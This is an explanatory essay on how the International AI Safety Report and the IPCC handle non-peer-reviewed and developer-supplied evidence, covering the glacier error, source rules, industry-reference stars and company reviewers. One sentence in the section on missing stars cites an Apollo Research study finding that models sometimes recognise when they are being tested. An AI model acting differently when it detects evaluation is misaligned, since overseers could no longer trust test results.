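# How AI assessment reports handle results that are not peer-reviewed or come from developers

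## What grey literature and developer-supplied results are

An AI assessment report brings together the evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well the safeguards work, for people who cannot test the systems themselves. Assessment bodies, such as expert panels, testing institutes and regulators, gather and judge this evidence. One such body, a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). AI systems change fast and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for firm proof may leave people exposed to those risks.

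Much of the evidence that arrives in time comes from the companies under assessment. Bengio and colleagues cite documents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote about their own models. They also cite security analyses by AI companies for the finding that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Hardly anyone outside these companies can see what their users do with a model. Much of the remaining evidence comes from papers that no journal has yet accepted.

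### The terms

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, illustrates most of the vocabulary. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and described it in a preprint, a research paper made public before peer review, or without it. In peer review, independent specialists check a study before a journal or conference publishes it. The R1 paper was peer-reviewed at the journal *Nature*, which published the revised version in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the referees' comments led the company to describe the model in less human terms and to clarify technical details, including the kinds of training data it had used and the model's safety. Journal readers often don't see this exchange. Nature (2025) announced in June of that year that it would publish the referees' reports and the authors' replies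 with every newly submitted paper that it accepted.

Grey literature is material published outside peer-reviewed journals, conferences and books, such as a company report, a government report or a blog post. In *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021) examined 446 reviews of software engineering research and found several definitions. Some reviewers listed types of document, some included anything without peer review, and others meant practitioners' writing or unpublished work. Kamei and colleagues use "shades" of grey, which depend on how much is known about the author's expertise and how much control the outlet has over what it publishes. Preprints are a borderline case. This report counts them as grey literature because they have not yet passed peer review, so the R1 paper was grey literature in January but no longer was by the end of September.

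A developer-supplied result is a finding about an AI system that comes from the company that built it, whether the company publishes it or shares it privately. For example, the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, used here as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. Scores also depend on the harness, the software and settings used to run the model on the benchmark. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% when each attempt counted on its own and 86.7% when the testers drew several answers to each question and took the most common one. The higher figure is not directly comparable with another model's single-attempt score, because the harnesses differ as well as the models.

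A third-party result is a finding by someone other than the developer, even if the developer gave access or money. For example, Huan Sun of Ohio State University and her colleagues tested R1 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks such as analysing and plotting data. They found that R1 was one of the best models at balancing ability against cost, though not the most accurate. A result's provenance is the record of who produced it and with what access, funding and method. The provenance of the 79.8% would include the fact that DeepSeek's staff tested DeepSeek's model and averaged over single attempts.

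Developers usually publish such results alongside a model in a system card, also called a model card or model report, which covers the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* of 2025 is an example. DeepSeek instead put its safety tests in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. It rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with its own risk control system switched on.

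A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome that could sway the person who produces or judges a result. An employee who scores the employer's model has one, and so does a peer reviewer who works for a competitor. Selective reporting means publishing only some of the results, so that the published ones mislead even if each is true. For example, a company might run its model on ten benchmarks and publish only the four on which the model leads.

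### Review, authorship and checkability

To judge whether a source is reliable, an assessor needs to ask separately whether the result was peer-reviewed, who produced it, and whether an outsider can check it. People tend to conflate these questions, and the R1 paper shows why each needs its own answer.

Scientific American describes DeepSeek's R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review, but the people who built it also wrote the paper and ran the tests. Review improved the text, but the scores are still developer-supplied, and referees seldom rerun an experiment of this size. Outsiders can check some of the paper's claims more easily than others. DeepSeek released the model, so anyone with the hardware can rerun the mathematics examination. For the training cost of $294,000, outsiders have little beyond the company's own account of its spending.

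Press reports had suggested that R1 learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, but it did not publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall, a referee and an engineer at the AI platform company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure. He thought it unlikely to matter much, since other laboratories had tried the training method and found that it probably works without such copying. Even after *Nature* accepted the paper, an AI governance researcher disputed its claims to novelty and low cost and criticised the review process in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a website of the journal's publisher.

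Results that are independent of the developer but not peer-reviewed are just as common. For example, a university group can test a model and post the scores on its blog without ever sending the work to a journal. If the post includes the questions and the code, other people can quickly repeat the test.

| Result | Peer-reviewed? | Producer | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's examination score in *Nature* | Yes | Developer | Yes, by running the released model |
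| R1's training cost in *Nature* | Yes | Developer | Barely |
| Score on a secret in-house test, in a system card | No | Developer | No, unless the developer shares the test |
| University test on a blog, with questions and code (invented) | No | Third party | Yes, given access to the model |

### Why assessors cannot leave unreviewed work out

The simplest rule would be to admit only peer-reviewed results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) came close to this in *AI Safety for Everyone*. Their search, which closed on 1 November 2023, covered two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research. They added some influential preprints by following citations from 11 well-known papers, for a total of 383 papers. They acknowledge that this method misses much work that appears first, or only, as preprints, along with research by AI companies and discussions on specialist forums. The largest group of papers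 deals with noisy data and outliers. The sample suits their purpose, which was to show that AI safety has roots in ordinary engineering, but a reader would learn little from it about what the newest models can do.

The most obvious difficulty with relying on peer review is delay. The *Nature* paper on R1 appeared eight months after the preprint, and by then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times. An assessment body that waited for peer review would have had to leave R1 out for most of 2025.

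A ban on unreviewed work would also be less strict than it looks, because reviewed papers rely on unreviewed ones. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) counts 6,252 publications from the United States between 2015 and 2024 that an index of scholarly journals lists under "AI" and "policy". Of these, 2,363 (38%) cite at least one paper from arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. In 2015, 3 of 108 did. A ban can also introduce bias, because journals prefer positive findings. One reason researchers give for reading grey literature is to find studies with negative results.

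Including the material without a method for judging it is not much better. In the sample of Kamei and colleagues, 126 reviews used grey literature, but only seven of them applied specific criteria to judge its quality. Consultants and companies produced the largest share of it, and 49% of the web links no longer worked, so later readers could not use those links to see what the reviewers had relied on.

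### What commenters send to US regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unreviewed work reaches US officials through public comments, which federal agencies generally have to invite in writing and consider before they make a rule. The researchers took 40 dockets related to AI (a docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information) and kept 2,664 comments after removing very short submissions and mass mailings. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cites and checked whether each research article had passed peer review by the day the comment was submitted.

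Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research in the comments, or 41.9%. The comments cited 921 different preprints, and 401 of them (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. An earlier estimate for computer science as a whole was as high as 66%. Tran and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how recent many of the preprints are. When the comments were submitted, an official could not have known which preprints would later pass peer review. Rejecting them all would have excluded several hundred that did, while accepting them all would have meant relying on several hundred that so far have not.

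Comments to the agencies from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Businesses did not flood the agencies with technical material, although theories of regulatory capture might predict that they would. Companies mostly cited websites. The share of preprints in the research they cited did not differ reliably from that of other commenters.

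Self-citation, where a commenter cites work from its own organisation, was concentrated in particular organisations more than in industry. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did it at least once, but 38 accounted for 54.8% of all cases, and those 38 include 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. The difference relevant to developer-supplied results is that 64.1% of companies' self-citations were to preprints (75 of 117), compared with 38.5% of universities'. The numbers are small, and the researchers offer the comparison only as a lead for further work.

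The study records that a commenter cited a source but not why, so a citation that attacks a paper counts the same as one that relies on it. It also does not show whether any citation influenced a regulator. Websites, the largest category, may include anything from technical reports to company blog posts. Authorship data are poorer for websites than for research articles, so the count may miss many cases of companies citing their own work. The study is also a preprint.

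### What developers stand to gain

Developers have a financial incentive to look capable, because customers choose between models, and investors between companies, partly on published scores. The sums are large, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 caused a sharp fall in the US stock market. The incentive encourages developers to use generous test harnesses and to choose benchmarks on which their models do well.

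The same developer wants to look safe, especially to regulators, who could delay a release or impose duties on the developer. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that companies' technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit them. On a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, a low score makes the developer look safer, and it can get one without saying anything false by testing with a weak harness or stopping early.

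Developers sometimes benefit from stressing danger. Buyers may take a warning that a model could help an amateur make a weapon as a sign that the model is powerful. The warning can also support a decision to keep the model closed, or a call for rules that a large company can afford and a small competitor cannot. It may be sincere and correct, but an assessor cannot assume that a developer is being candid just because it reports bad news. The assessor also cannot apply one standard discount to everything a developer reports, because the likely direction of the error changes with the test and the audience.

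A true statement about a test result can still mislead readers, and an invented example shows how much. Suppose that a safety test passes a good model 90% of the time and a bad model 10% of the time. A developer runs it once and reports a pass. A good model is nine times as likely to pass as a bad one (0.9 / 0.1), so a reader who started with even odds should now put the chance that the model is good at 90%.

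If the developer can make up to five independent tries and report only a pass, a good model will almost certainly produce one, with probability 1 − 0.1^5 = 0.99999. A bad model fails all five tries with probability 0.9^5 = 0.59, so it produces at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41. The ratio of the two pass probabilities falls to about 2.4 to 1, and the same reader should be only 71% confident that the model is good. With twenty tries, the ratio is about 1.1 to 1, and a reported pass is almost no evidence that the model is good.

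The reported pass is real in every version of the example, but the number of tries behind it differs, and the reader does not know that number. Suppose the developer had made all five tries and published the results, which were one pass and four failures. Each failure favours "bad" by 9 to 1, and the pass cancels one failure, so the full record would favour "bad" by 9^3, or 729, to 1.

Repeated runs of a real test are rarely independent, since a model that fails a question today will probably fail it tomorrow. To that extent, the example overstates the damage. But a developer can also vary the harness, the model version and the choice of benchmark, and a referee who receives only the passing result can't see any of these changes. An outsider who runs the test once, having promised to publish any result, restores the 9 to 1 ratio.

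## The IPCC: rules for non-peer-reviewed sources after the glacier error

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, assesses existing research on climate change for the world's governments but does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists evaluate the research and write the reports, and government representatives approve the summaries line by line.

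IPCC scientists face the same choice about unreviewed material as people who assess AI. The IPCC had a written rule for such material before 2007, but the rule did not prevent the glacier error, the panel's best-known mistake, which appeared in a report that year.

### How the 2035 claim reached the report

The mistake is in a 938-page volume on the impacts of climate change, part of the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report. In the chapter on Asia, the authors wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. In the next sentence, however, they predicted that the glaciers would probably still cover 100,000 square kilometres by that year, down from 500,000. They cited a 2005 report by the conservation organisation WWF.

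Vaughan (2010), in *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*, reported that the magazine New Scientist had traced the date to a 1999 interview with a scientist. According to Leake and Hastings (2010), in *UN Climate Chief Admits Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers Warning*, New Scientist had itself turned that interview into a news story, and the scientists behind the warning admitted that they had based it on the story. From the magazine, the claim passed into a report by the campaigning group WWF and then into an IPCC assessment. No published study of the glaciers supported the date.

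The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review of the IPCC by an umbrella body for the world's science academies, uses the IPCC's own file of comments and replies to reconstruct how the error passed through two rounds of expert review. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. The second draft drew 12 expert comments, two of them about the false statement. David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University noticed the contradiction between the two sentences: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The IPCC authors left the text unchanged and noted that they had missed this one.

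Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the very large Karakoram glaciers in the western Himalaya, which measurements suggested were expanding. She named papers for the authors to read. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers and would consider them for the final version. The Council found that if they had done so, they would have come across two peer-reviewed articles that were at least more cautious about the glaciers' disappearance. One described widespread glacier expansion in the central Karakoram in the late 1990s.

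Other comments were about the thin sourcing. Clair Hanson, of the working group's support staff, remarked that the whole section had one reference, and the authors replied that they had added more. The Indian government called the claim in the draft summary for policymakers "a very drastic conclusion" and wanted it either supported with a reference or deleted. The writing team cut that part of the summary to a few lines per region. The claim stayed in the chapter, and part of it stayed in the volume's technical summary.

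The WWF report was only partly to blame for the error. A reviewer had told the IPCC authors where to find better, peer-reviewed evidence. The InterAcademy Council blamed them for not considering reviewers' comments carefully and not evaluating the unreviewed source well enough. It also blamed the Review Editors, the scientists who check that authors deal properly with comments.

On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) acknowledged that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its drafters had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence. It offered no corrected date, but stood by the Fourth Assessment Report's broader conclusion that the loss of glaciers and snow cover would speed up during the century and reduce water supplies in regions that depend on meltwater.

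### The label that disappeared

The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman then asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures. Annex 2 of those procedures already covered sources that were unpublished or not peer-reviewed. The IPCC's *Notes on the Informal Task Group on Procedures* (2010) reproduce the old text, which required authors to assess each such source critically and send in a copy, with a note on whether the underlying data were public and the names of one or two people who could answer questions about the source. A statement that the source was not published had to follow its entry in the reference list.

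The InterAcademy Council considered these rules adequate but found that authors did not always follow them. It found few of the required labels in the 2007 volumes. It recommended that the IPCC enforce the procedure, give authors more specific guidance on evaluating unreviewed sources, add guidelines on which types are unacceptable, and flag unreviewed sources appropriately in its reports.

In October 2010 the Panel, the IPCC's assembly of governments, agreed with this recommendation, which included flagging unreviewed sources. In May 2011 it replaced Annex 2 with a new text that lists unacceptable sources but drops the label for unreviewed ones, the only flag the rules had contained. A single sentence replaces the label and places all sources in the report's reference section. In its record of the decisions, the IPCC (2011) quotes the recommendation in full, including the part about flagging,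 and repeats that the Panel had agreed with it. It gives no reason for leaving the flag out and does not present the omission as a refusal.

The old label's wording may have counted against it. It marked sources as "not published", while the Council understood it as a mark for sources that were not peer-reviewed. Government reports are usually published but seldom peer-reviewed by a journal, so the label would have been false for many of the documents that most needed one. The new annex also has a wider scope. The old one covered only unpublished and unreviewed sources, whereas authors must now critically assess information "from any source". The Panel may have seen less need to label some sources when every source had to be checked.

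Another difficulty is that many references would carry a flag. *Physical and economic bias in climate change research* (Bjurström and Polk, 2011) analysed the IPCC's Third Assessment Report of 2001. According to the InterAcademy Council, the report had 14,000 references, and peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of those in Working Group I (physical science), 59% in Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) and 36% in Working Group III (ways to limit climate change). These figures are old, and the other references may include some carefully reviewed books and reports. Even so, flagging everything outside the journals would have marked nearly two thirds of Working Group III's references, which would do little to show readers which sources to doubt.

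A flag would not have done much for the glacier paragraph either. Readers could already see that it cited "WWF, 2005", and a flag would have shown only the status of that report, when the weakness was in the news story behind it. But flags do let reviewers find unreviewed sources quickly and let outsiders count them without working through the reference list entry by entry. The International AI Safety Report puts a star only on references to company work.

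### What authors may now cite

The IPCC's procedures, as amended in October, contain the same Annex 2 (IPCC, 2013). Authors must give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and other organisations, which the annex describes as sources of "crucial information", but they then have an extra responsibility to ensure that the source and its information are sound.

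The IPCC excludes some types of source entirely or almost entirely. Many respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire had suggested a list of sources to exclude, and the Panel adopted only part of it.

| Type of source | Many respondents, 2010 | Annex 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs | Inappropriate | Not acceptable |
| Newspaper articles | Inappropriate | In general not valid |
| Magazines | Not on the list | In general not valid |
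| Social networking sites, broadcast media | Not on the list | Not acceptable |
| Personal communications of scientific results | Not on the list | Not acceptable |
| Press releases | Inappropriate | No specific rule |
| Advocacy groups' reports | Inappropriate | No specific rule; reports from "other organizations" allowed |
| Proprietary data | Inappropriate | No specific rule; authors must lodge a copy of any non-public source |

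Under this text, IPCC authors could not cite a scientist's remark in an interview, and could hardly cite a magazine story that repeated it, but they could still cite a WWF report that repeated the magazine story. The exclusions apply to the document they cite, so a claim they may not take directly can still enter through an acceptable report unless somebody checks that report's sources.

The main protection is therefore the authors' own assessment of each source, for which the IPCC has a separate guidance note. The September 2010 draft, in the IPCC's notes, contains eight questions, and the Panel endorsed a revised version that October. Authors should establish which organisation produced the document, what qualifications its writers have and what it adds to the IPCC's report. They should check whether a journal article has the same information and whether other evidence supports or contradicts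 it. They should also find out why the document was written, who paid for the research, who, if anyone, reviewed it and how credible those reviewers were. If the researcher or publisher could seem to have a bias or an agenda, authors need to decide on caveats. Finally, they should ask why the information did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

The question about contradicting evidence should have led the Asia chapter team to the Karakoram papers. None of the eight questions is about where a document got its information, which was the weak point of the WWF report. The question about funding and bias matters most for an industry report, since Annex 2 has no rule on conflicts of interest in a source. An author who uses a company's figures for its own product has to consider the company's stake, but readers learn of it only if the author writes the caveat.

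If a source is not publicly or commercially available, the authors must send the full reference and a copy to the working group's support staff. The working group's leaders then show it to any reviewer who asks during the review. After publication, the IPCC's secretariat keeps the copy so that it can investigate alleged errors. The annex does not give the public the same access, so the finished report may include statements whose sources only the authors, the staff and some of the reviewers have been able to see. Outsiders usually have even less access to a company's unpublished test results.

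The 2010 guidance is stricter about papers awaiting journal publication. Chapter authors may cite a manuscript in the first or second draft if it has been submitted for peer review and the support staff have a copy. To keep it in the final draft, they must show that a journal has accepted it, using a letter from the editor, a digital identifier or the journal's website. If the acceptance does not arrive in time, they must remove the reference and any statement that has no other support. Had DeepSeek's R1 paper been on climate, IPCC authors could have used it in a draft once the company had submitted it to *Nature*, but in the final draft only after the journal had accepted it. A company report never submitted to a journal faces no such deadline, but it has to pass the eight questions, and IPCC authors judge the answers.

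### Practical and local knowledge

Some respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire wanted the IPCC to use only peer-reviewed literature. The Council disagreed, because the IPCC would then have to ignore valuable information. Its examples include very large data sets and detailed model results in Working Group I, reports by farmer cooperatives and aid organisations in Working Group II, and company reports and industry journals in Working Group III. Farmers and engineers who solve a problem often have no reason to write a journal article about it. The Council also said that indigenous or traditional knowledge can help show which ways of adapting to climate change are cheap and workable.

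The present rule allows most of this. Cooperatives' reports and industry studies are both admissible. The ban on personal communications covers scientific results, so it does not obviously apply to what a farmer knows about local water supplies. The remaining barriers are practical. Somebody has to write the knowledge down in a form that authors can cite and assess, and a source in another language needs an English summary.

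There is some evidence that IPCC reports also miss useful knowledge for reasons other than their source rules. *A topography of climate change research* compares recent IPCC reports with a map of the climate literature and finds that technical knowledge relevant to solutions is under-represented, especially in agriculture and engineering. A ban on blogs cannot explain this gap, because the comparison is with research literature. Bjurström and Polk attribute the problem partly to the research community, because the IPCC reproduces its emphasis on physical science and economics.

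IPCC authors may also be stricter in practice than Annex 2 requires. In *Peer Review* (2022), a lead author of the Sixth Assessment Report lists typical reasons for rejecting a reviewer's comment, and one is that no published, peer-reviewed literature supports it. An author who applied that test to everything would exclude the government and industry reports that Annex 2 allows. The chapter also shows why authors keep the test. Working Group I cited over 14,000 publications in that assessment, and some reviewers still pressed its authors to consider blogs and personal "audits". Journal peer review filters out most such material for authors who already have too much to read. The objection that the IPCC neglects practical knowledge is therefore a stronger criticism of how authors work, and of the research available to them, than of the rule's wording.

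### Drafts, comments and replies

The other safeguard against a bad source is the review of the IPCC's own text. Authors first comment on one another's rough chapters. Outside experts then review the first complete draft, normally for eight weeks, and experts and governments review the second for at least as long. Finally, governments comment on the summary for policymakers and approve it line by line. Anyone with some relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, a practice the IPCC (2011) confirmed that November. It also allowed up to four Review Editors per chapter, because the editors' workload had grown.

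An IPCC reviewer can suggest changes, including removing a statement, but cannot recommend rejection as a journal's referee can. The lead authors have the final say, but they must answer every comment and give a reason for each one they reject.

Under a decision of May 2011, the IPCC publishes the drafts sent out for formal review, the comments and the authors' replies as soon as possible after the Panel accepts the final report. Until then the drafts are confidential. Publication comes too late to keep an error out of the finished report, but it lets outsiders see whether a reviewer raised the problem and how the authors responded. The InterAcademy Council's account of the glacier error depended on this kind of record, which included the reply "missed to clarify this one". Knowing that outsiders will read their replies also gives authors a reason to answer comments more carefully.

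The number of comments makes this harder. *Peer Review* reports that reviewers submitted about 90,000 on the Fourth Assessment Report and 199,630 on the Sixth. The lead author who wrote it says that review dramatically improved the draft, and that reviewers with no scientific affiliation occasionally found significant errors. But the author also agrees with the InterAcademy Council that some comments may not get enough attention under time pressure. One of the three Review Editors for the author's own IPCC chapter was exceptionally diligent, and the other two were less so. A comment like Hayley Fowler's could be overlooked again, though an outsider could now find it more easily afterwards.

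### Correcting a published report

In 2010 the IPCC had no agreed procedure for handling a factual error of this size, and the InterAcademy Council noted criticism that the IPCC's responses were slow and inadequate. The Panel adopted an error protocol in May 2011 and amended it in October 2013. Anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the current leaders of the relevant working group. The protocol covers only errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. Nobody can use it to add later research or reopen a difference of opinion. The glacier claim would have qualified, since the contrary evidence was available before publication.

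The working group's leaders and its elected bureau first decide whether the complaint deserves action. If they do not agree to dismiss it, they consult the chapter's coordinating lead authors, and the next step depends on the answer:

- If the authors accept that there is an error, they draft a correction for the bureau to approve. When they lack the expertise, a review team with at least two experts from outside the chapter proposes one within two months.
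- If the authors deny the error, two bureau members and at least one author from the current assessment, or an outside expert if no such author is available, examine the text. When this group finds an error and cannot agree with the authors on a correction, the IPCC's chairman appoints a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter.

The IPCC posts the correction on its website and tells the person who complained. If the authors accept the error but there is still no agreement on a correction after an independent committee has proposed one, the chairman signs a "Contested Erratum". This public notice describes the alleged error and leaves the matter for a later assessment. The working group's leaders and bureau can also close a case at the first step without asking anyone from outside the IPCC.

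## The International AI Safety Report: criteria for sources and marks on company work

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment. Governments agreed to it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. It summarises existing research and does not recommend policies. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, so the people who produce it have had far less time than the IPCC to decide what they may cite and how to label it.

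The British government started the project and still supports it. Its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Yoshua Bengio as chair and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Most of the team work at universities or non-profit research groups, and none is listed as working for a large AI developer. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers jointly had "full discretion" over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

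Governments have less influence over the text than they do at the IPCC. They nominate experts to an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback, but they do not approve a summary line by line. The writers therefore make most decisions about sources.

### Six criteria for a good source

Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition, acknowledged that not all the sources were peer-reviewed, because the field was developing so quickly. He promised to cite only high-quality sources and gave six criteria for recognising them:

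- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages comprehensively with the existing literature, cites other people's work where appropriate and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of methods critically.
- It clearly states the limitations of those methods.
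- It has influenced the scientific community.

Most of Bengio's six criteria are what a referee would look for, so the writers are in effect doing part of a journal's work themselves. A reader who knows the field can check four of them (literature, objections, methods and limitations) from the document alone. But none of the six covers who produced the work, who paid for it or whether outsiders can see the data. A company's report on its own model could therefore meet them all without anyone considering the company's stake in the result. The IPCC's guidance on Annex 2, by contrast, has authors ask who funded a source and who reviewed it.

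It is also unclear how strictly the writers apply the list. Bengio wrote that the criteria "include" these six, so there may be others, and he did not say how many a source has to meet. Taken literally, the second criterion would exclude most system cards, since their purpose is not to review the literature. The criterion about influence may favour large developers over small university groups. A system card for a leading model has many expert readers within days, while a good paper that appeared last month has probably had little influence yet unless its authors are already well known.

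*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, repeats the six points almost word for word but calls them "indicators" instead of "criteria", without explaining the change. "Indicators" fits the practice better, because a source can be good without showing all six.

The January 2025 edition also shows how hard it is to keep to such a list when the news comes from a company. It covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. After that date, OpenAI shared early test results for o3, a model it had not yet released. Bengio added a chair's note at the front, calling the results evidence that AI progress might stay fast or even accelerate. One score, on a test of abstract reasoning, was a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He advised readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the writers finished.

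A first announcement of test scores is unlikely to meet the indicators on literature, objections and limitations. But leaving o3 out would have made the report out of date on the day it appeared. Bengio therefore kept the results apart from the main text, under his own name, and added that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world. This is a reasonable way to handle late company results, and stricter than adding them to the capabilities chapter without comment.

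The introduction to the 2026 edition omits the six points and the statement that not all sources are peer-reviewed. Bengio and colleagues do not explain the omission. They write only that the analysis draws on a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025, and that they identify gaps where uncertainty is high.

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
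|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Introduction acknowledges sources without peer review | Yes | Yes | No |
| The six points | "Criteria" | "Indicators" | Not in the introduction |
| Companies thanked as reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |

In practice, the 2026 edition cites a wide range of sources, including blog posts from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a Reuters news story about Meta's spending plans. The METR posts are a good reason not to copy the IPCC's ban on blogs. METR publishes some of its test results on its blog first, so a ban would exclude independent results but still allow company reports.

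### What the star means

The 2026 edition marks company work with an asterisk. It follows many of the reference numbers, both in the list and in the text, so a reader sees "33*" next to the claim. In the note at the head of the list, Bengio and colleagues explain that the asterisk denotes "industry-affiliated references". A reference qualifies if a for-profit AI company published it, or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company.

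The star therefore shows who produced a source, but not whether anyone reviewed it. The IPCC's old label marked only a source's publication status. The star is probably more useful for AI, where preprints are so common that marking every one would not help readers much. Of the first 100 references, 49 give a preprint server as the place of publication, and 23 of those have no star. Some of these preprints went through peer review long ago. For example, the list gives only the preprint of a 2014 paper on machine translation that Bengio co-wrote, although a conference accepted it the following year.

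How much of the evidence comes from companies? The list has at least 1,450 entries, numbered in the order in which the text first cites them. A hand count of two blocks gives very different answers:

| References | Main subject | Starred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–242 | How AI works and what it can do | 81 | 33% |
| 1352–1450 | Mostly society's resilience to AI harms | 8 | 8% |

Together, the blocks cover about a quarter of the list, and 26% of their entries have a star. The blocks are not a random sample, so the share for the whole list could be higher or lower. The difference between the blocks is more informative than their combined share. Developers know most about what their models can do, while research on disaster planning or media literacy comes from universities and public bodies.

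The 33% still needs correcting because it includes references that only show that a product exists, which doesn't take an independent study. An early table lists examples of AI products, such as language models, image generators and agents, and cites a source for each. The table accounts for most of the first 39 references and for 31 of the 81 stars. One starred reference is the home page of a company that sells an AI agent. Without the first 39 references, the share with a star falls to 25% (50 of 203).

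The share is similar in the section on biological and chemical risks, where 18 of the 81 different sources cited (22%) have a star. These counts include sources cited in boxes and figures.

### Where the star is missing

These counts probably understate the companies' contribution, because the stars do not always follow the stated rule. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has no star, although most of its eight authors worked at Google. The *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3, a model of biological molecules from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and the 2022 paper in which OpenAI's researchers described how they trained models to follow instructions also have no star. All three papers meet the condition that more than half the authors are affiliated with an AI company.

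The opposite mistake also occurs. Octo, a model for controlling robots, has a star although most of its authors were at universities. The three papers without stars all appeared in a journal or at a peer-reviewed conference, while the list cites Octo as a preprint. Whoever added the stars may have looked more at where a paper appeared than at who wrote it. Four examples are too few to establish this, but they show that a source without a star is not necessarily independent.

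Even when applied correctly, the rule leaves some company involvement unmarked. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to study its o3 model. Bengio and colleagues cite the study to show that models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. It has no star because OpenAI's staff were a minority of the authors. Bengio and colleagues also give no star to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, when they cite it for a study of biological risk that it is helping to fund. This follows the wording of the rule because the consortium is a non-profit, not a for-profit company, but its members are AI developers.

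The star also does not mark other kinds of interest. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helps run the secretariat, is the source of a chart showing how well two models performed on tasks relevant to copying themselves. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a member of the writing group and the first author of the survey used for a figure on AI agents. IPCC authors also cite their own work, and it would be hard to find experts who had published nothing worth citing. Readers can find these links by comparing the list of contributors with the references, but a paper's funding is harder to find because the references do not include it.

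### Company reviewers

The review of the 2026 edition had two stages. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts in their field. The writers then combined these into one draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.

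More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members of the panel. The United States had a member in 2024 and 2025 but is not among the countries named in 2026, although several of the largest developers are American. The 24 senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that it is a normal technology. At least one of them would probably object to a one-sided account of the evidence.

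Companies have become more involved with each edition. In the interim edition, Bengio thanked five UK-based organisations for comments, none of them a company. The January 2025 acknowledgements listed 14 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The 2026 list has 18, now including OpenAI. The civil society list has 30 organisations, though one is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Bengio and colleagues also thank dozens of informal reviewers by name without giving their affiliations, including James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

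Asking developers to comment is useful because they can point out that the writers have misread a test or confused two versions of a model, and often nobody else could. But a developer may also press for a milder description of its own product. The writers' discretion gives the text some protection, since no company can veto a sentence. Publishing the companies' requests would protect it better.

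Outsiders currently can't see the review record of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues describe no step at which the drafts, comments or replies become public, whereas the IPCC publishes all three after it accepts a report. If an error like the one about the Himalayan glaciers appeared in the AI report, an outsider could not tell whether a reviewer had noticed it. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI or Anthropic commented on the passages about their own models, or how the writers responded.

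The interim edition ended with a short section for differing views. The contents pages of the two later editions list no such section, so readers now learn of disagreements mainly through phrases such as "some experts argue" in the text.

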